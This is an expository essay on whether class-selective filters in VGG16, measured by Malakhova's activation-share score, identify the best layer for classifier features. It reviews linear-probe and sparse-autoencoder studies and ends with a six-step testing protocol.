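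In the last block, silencing the most selective filters did more damage than silencing random ones throughout training, even on this unfavourable measure. If VGG16 behaves similarly, it is more likely to use its selective filters in block 5 than in the lower layers, where Malakhova found many for cars and face-like objects. The comparison is uncertain because Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the early selective filters work as shortcuts, sending their responses to later layers through connections that skip the layers between, which VGG16 lacks.

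## Whether the score shows which layer to take features from

Somebody who builds a new classifier on VGG16's responses doesn't need the original network to use its face filters, as long as the new classifier can. Malakhova offers her test for this purpose, as a way to find the layer with the best features for a class. Her argument has three steps:

1. Some layers have more filters selective for the class than others.
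2. Filters selective for a class carry the information a classifier needs to recognise it.
3. A classifier will therefore do well with features from a layer that has many selective filters, or with selective filters combined from several layers.

Her paper doesn't train a classifier to check the conclusion. It also leaves open whether the number or the proportion of selective filters matters. Ten selective filters out of 64 is a higher proportion than 40 out of 512, but a classifier could well get more information from the 40. But if all 40 responded to every picture in the same way, the classifier would get no more information from them than from a single filter.

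### A class that no single filter reveals

A layer can hold all the information a classifier needs even if none of its filters are selective. Suppose two filters both respond more strongly to brighter pictures, but filter A's response is 1 higher for a face and filter B's is 1 higher for anything else. The table gives their responses to four faces and four other pictures, from dark to bright.

| Pictures | Filter A | Filter B | A minus B |
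|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1, 11, 21, 31 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Others | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 1, 11, 21, 31 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |

Filter A's face share is 64/124, or 0.52, and chance is 0.50. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight pictures as faces, 27 give a share at least that high, so the p-value is 0.39. Filter B's face share is 0.48. Neither filter would count as face-selective, but a linear classifier can get all eight pictures right by subtracting B from A, which cancels the brightness.

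The preferences in such an example can be as small as we like, but they can't all be zero. If faces and other pictures had the same average response in every filter, any weighted sum of the filters would have the same average for both, and no threshold on that sum could separate them perfectly. So if a linear classifier can separate them perfectly, at least one filter's score must reflect some preference, though a few hundred images may be too few to detect it.

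A filter can also be informative because it responds weakly to a class. *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues, 2017) compares each VGG16 filter's responses to one class with its responses to all the others, for every class in 11 collections of images. The measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and it runs from −1, when every response to the class is lower than every other response, to 1, when every response to the class is higher. One node, in the similar network VGG19, seems to respond to colourful flying animals on branches. In a collection of bird photographs it scored −0.87 for brown pelicans, so a weak response is good evidence of a pelican or another dull-coloured water bird. Its activation share for pelicans would be very low, so a count of pelican-selective filters would leave it out. In the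 convolutional layers, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found about as much information in unusually weak responses as in unusually strong ones.

A high class total can include units that could mislead a classifier about part of the class. In the conference talk *Why Latent Representations in Convolutional Neural Networks Fall Outside Visual Space*, Malakhova (2018) describes units that are highly selective for some members of a category but inhibited by other members that look similar. Such a unit could still have a high activation share for the class.

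### How many filters a class needs

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* measured how many filters a classifier needs for each of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik used pictures cropped to single objects and took the largest response of each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, as Malakhova does. For each class they trained a linear classifier, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. For some of the classes, the table gives the number of filters needed to reach 50 and 90 per cent of the full layer's performance.

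| Class | Filters for 50 per cent | Filters for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Although this network had no general label for people, "person" needed the fewest filters of all 20 classes, so looking for single filters is probably more useful for people than for most classes. For sofas, the best filter alone is a poor guide to what the layer can do. But these figures don't show how well the filters with the highest activation shares would perform, because the ranking used weights that the classifier learned for all 256 filters together.

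Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made a similar comparison for the 1,189 concepts in Broden, the collection used for Network Dissection. For each concept and each convolutional layer of AlexNet, they trained one classifier on all the filters and another on a single filter. The classifier with all the filters did at least as well as the single-filter one for 85 to 90 per cent of the concepts, depending on the layer. When the task was to mark the pixels that belong to the concept, combining filters multiplied the overlap score by two to four in networks trained with labels, and by five to six in networks trained without them. The score rose by a factor of up to four even for colours, which one might expect a single filter to capture.

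In the last layer, the combination did worse for 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training examples. With so few examples, a classifier with a weight for every filter can fit chance details of the training pictures, so one well-chosen filter may be safer for anyone with few photographs.

Fong and Vedaldi also give the best evidence for the assumption that a selective filter is a useful one. They compared each filter's own overlap score for a concept with the weight it received in the combination, treating negative weights as zero. The two were significantly correlated for 82 per cent of the concepts in the last convolutional layer and 47 per cent in the first. With 256 filters, though, a correlation of only 0.16 is significant at their level of 0.01. A filter's own score is therefore some guide to its value to a classifier, but it can be a rough one, and it misses filters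 that help by counting against the class.

### Selectivity at different depths

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik's results also allow a comparison of whole layers. They measured selectivity by taking all the responses above a threshold and calculating the entropy of their class labels, which is low when most of them come from one class, and then combined the results for all thresholds. By this measure, selectivity rose from the first layer to the seventh. So did the mean average precision of a classifier trained on each layer:

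| Layer | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| First convolutional | 24.4 |
| Second | 45.1 |
| Third | 50.5 |
| Fourth | 54.2 |
| Fifth | 65.6 |
| First fully connected | 72.1 |
| Second fully connected | 74.3 |

This supports Malakhova's argument, since the most selective layers were also the best for classification. But always taking the last hidden layer leads to the same choice without any test. A selectivity score is useful for choosing a layer only if it identifies the cases where that rule is wrong.

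Fine-tuning made the fully connected layers more selective and hardly changed the first four convolutional layers. Whether the fifth changed much depended on the version of the measure. Among the most selective ten per cent of filters, entropy fell by 6.5 per cent in the first fully connected layer and 5.2 per cent in the second. On a small set of object-detection images, updating only these two layers gave almost the full benefit of fine-tuning, with a mean average precision of 53.3 compared with 54.1 for updating all layers. With about three times as many labelled objects, the difference grew to 3.2 points. A selectivity count made before fine-tuning can therefore be out of date afterwards, mainly in the most commonly used layers.

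Counting selective filters can also favour the wrong layer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used shuffled labels to set a cut-off for each image collection, then counted the feature-class pairs that passed. In six collections that overlap with ImageNet's labels only partly or not at all, such as birds, food and indoor scenes, a smaller proportion passed in the fully connected layers than in the convolutional ones. Yet the earlier studies they review generally got the best classification from a fully connected layer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues explain that one strongly discriminative feature is more useful for classification than two moderate ones. The fully connected layers are also much larger, which may be another reason.

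Malakhova's later paper, *Information representation space in artificial and biological neural networks* (2020), helps to explain why a count means different things at different depths. It measured how well the similarities between images inside a network correlate with the statistics of the images and with the classes that the network has to assign. The correlation with image statistics was 0.63 in the first convolutional layer and 0.44 in the second. The correlation with the classes was 0.35 in the last convolutional layers and reached 0.73 in the fully connected ones. A car-selective filter in the first two layers is therefore more likely to reflect the colours and contrasts of car photographs than anything specific to cars.

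The high correlation in the fully connected layers doesn't guarantee good features for faces, because the classes are ImageNet's. Malakhova's 2025 summary of her thesis, *Исследование и интерпретация при помощи искусственных нейронных сетей механизмов описания зрительных образов* (in Russian), reports much the same pattern for VGG16. It adds that pictures of two kinds of bird became more alike in the higher layers, even though the network had to tell them apart. A late layer may therefore be better for recognising birds but worse for distinguishing some kinds of bird.

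The summary also gives a figure that the 2018 paper lacks. VGG16 had the most face-selective filters in its middle layers, with about 80 each in the third layer of block 4 and the second layer of block 5, or about 16 per cent of each layer's filters. VGG-Face, which was trained only on faces, had fewer. The count would therefore be a poor guide to choosing features for recognising individuals, because it would favour VGG16 over VGG-Face. Malakhova suggests that VGG-Face's filters serve to tell faces apart rather than to detect them.

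She also compared classifying images by each filter's average response in a layer with classifying them by how the filters' responses vary together. In the intermediate layers, the second method did 15 to 20 per cent better. She concludes that methods which treat one neuron as a category detector have limited use, a much more cautious view than her 2018 paper took.

### Combining features from several layers

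*An Out-of-the-box Full-network Embedding for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) supports Malakhova's suggestion of combining layers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues give a linear classifier 12,416 features, one for each convolutional filter in VGG16 and each node in its first two fully connected layers. They report that this embedding outperforms features from a single layer. However, it includes every filter regardless of selectivity, so the gain is not evidence for choosing filters by their score.

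*Head2Toe* (2022) chooses features by a different criterion. It trains a linear classifier on features from all layers, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, and keeps the features with the largest weights. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) tried this method on a very large network. Across a benchmark of 19 tasks, the method did 7 per cent better than a classifier on the last layer, but training took about 50 times as much compute. It helped on only one of four other common tasks.

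### A linear probe for each layer

The direct way to find the best layer is to train a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer and compare the results. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) credits Alain and Bengio with introducing linear probes as a diagnostic tool in 2017. A probe for faces in VGG16 would leave the network's weights unchanged, learn one weight per filter from some of the labelled images, and classify the rest. It needs the same recorded responses as Malakhova's score, and training it usually takes seconds for a layer of 512 filters.

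| | Activation share | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Two sums and a division for each filter | Training one classifier for each layer |
| Images | Separate images to confirm the chosen filters | Separate images to measure accuracy |
| Result | Each filter's preference | How well the whole layer separates the class |
| Main gap | Information spread over several filters | Which filters are responsible |

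A probe needs more care when the test set is small. Malakhova had 300 images, and a layer with 512 filters gives 512 numbers for each. With more numbers per image than images, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any labelling of the training images, even a random one, so its accuracy on them is meaningless. Its accuracy on new faces would be imprecise, because there are only 75 faces to divide between training and testing. The probe also needs a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

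Probes can also test the steps of Malakhova's calculation. When Agrawal, Girshick and Malik kept only the largest response in each map, precision fell from 65.6 to 62.5 in the fifth convolutional layer but rose from 50.7 to 54.1 in the third, so taking the maximum seems to lose little. They also replaced every response above zero with 1, which lowered precision in the second fully connected layer only from 74.1 to 73.7. Precision there depended almost entirely on which nodes responded, whereas activation share also depends on how strongly they responded.

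Like a selectivity score, a probe can rely on the asphalt in photographs of cars instead of the cars. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained probes on early, middle and deep layers to name textures. In most of the networks, the deep-layer probes were the most accurate on pictures from the collection they were trained on. But probes trained on one collection failed to generalise to the others, so the most accurate layer on one collection may not be the best for other photographs.

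### Comparisons of layers in 2026

Recent comparisons mostly concern vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch's representation draw on the others. Odonnat and colleagues trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 such networks and 18 image datasets. They used the last layer's output as the baseline and looked for the best alternative, either in another layer or at an intermediate step within a layer.

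The gains depended strongly on the task. In a DINOv2 network with 307 million parameters, the best alternative added 0.1 percentage points on photographs of flowers and 8.4 on Quickdraw, a collection of sketches. Across the collections, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with task difficulty, measured by the standard probe's average error. These gains are upper limits because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best location by its accuracy on the test images.

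The choice of step within a layer mattered more than the choice of layer. In 64.8 per cent of the 270 combinations of network and collection, the best features came straight after the activation function in the layer's feedforward part. This step is perhaps a transformer's closest counterpart to a filter's response after ReLU. Its output usually has more numbers than the layer's output, which may explain some of its advantage.

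An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), attributed the poorer results of deep layers mainly to differences between the pre-training images and the new ones. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) found that the best layers also depend on how the network was trained. Its method selected the final layers of a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, but earlier layers of CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. The layers it selected in CLIP changed with the task.

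These results suggest that a late layer of VGG16 is a sensible default for faces, because the network's training photographs contained many of them. Testing different layers is more worthwhile for sketches, medical scans and other images unlike those in ImageNet. None of these studies compared selectivity counts with probes, so whether a count would find the better layer for such images remains untested.

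### Directions instead of filters

If a class depends on a combination of filters, we could score the combination instead of each filter separately. We could look for suitable combinations without labels by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's responses as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a weighted mixture of the original filters, and its strength for an image is a single number, so Malakhova's calculation works on it unchanged.

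Sparse autoencoders are meant to replace units that respond to several unrelated things with directions that each have one meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored how consistently units in these models keep to one meaning, with and without an autoencoder. Autoencoders with more directions found more directions that kept to one meaning. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which is more cautious, trained autoencoders with 16,384 directions on a ResNet-18. Their directions became more consistent in meaning when training gave more weight to units that were already consistent, so the result depends partly on the original units.

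Scoring directions would need a much larger test set. The autoencoder on ResNet-18 used only 16 directions for each image, so with 300 images, each direction would be active for an average of 0.3 images. Many directions would respond to only one image, and each of these would get a perfect activation share for that image's class.

### A protocol for choosing features

Training the probes is enough to find the best layer. The full protocol also tests the assumption in Malakhova's paper that activation share identifies useful filters.

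1. Collect at least 400 images per class, from several sources, with similar backgrounds in every class. Remove near-duplicates and divide the images into a selection set (half of them), a validation set and a test set.
2. Calculate every filter's activation share from class averages on the selection set. Record d′ as well, with its sign, so that filters with unusually weak responses to the class also show up.
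3. Shuffle the labels a few thousand times to set a cut-off that allows for the number of filters. Repeat the whole test on a copy of VGG16 with random weights.
4. Recalculate the scores of the filters that passed on the validation set, and report these instead of the original ones.
5. Train a probe for each layer on the selection set, and choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on the validation set. In that layer, train further probes on the 20 filters with the highest activation shares, on the 20 with the largest probe weights, and on many random sets of 20. Measure them all on the test set. If the filters with the highest shares do no better than random ones, the score is no help in choosing features for this class.
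6. Silence the selective filters while keeping the full layer's probe unchanged, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from silencing random filters in the same layer. Then retrain the probe without the selective filters, to check whether the others can replace them.
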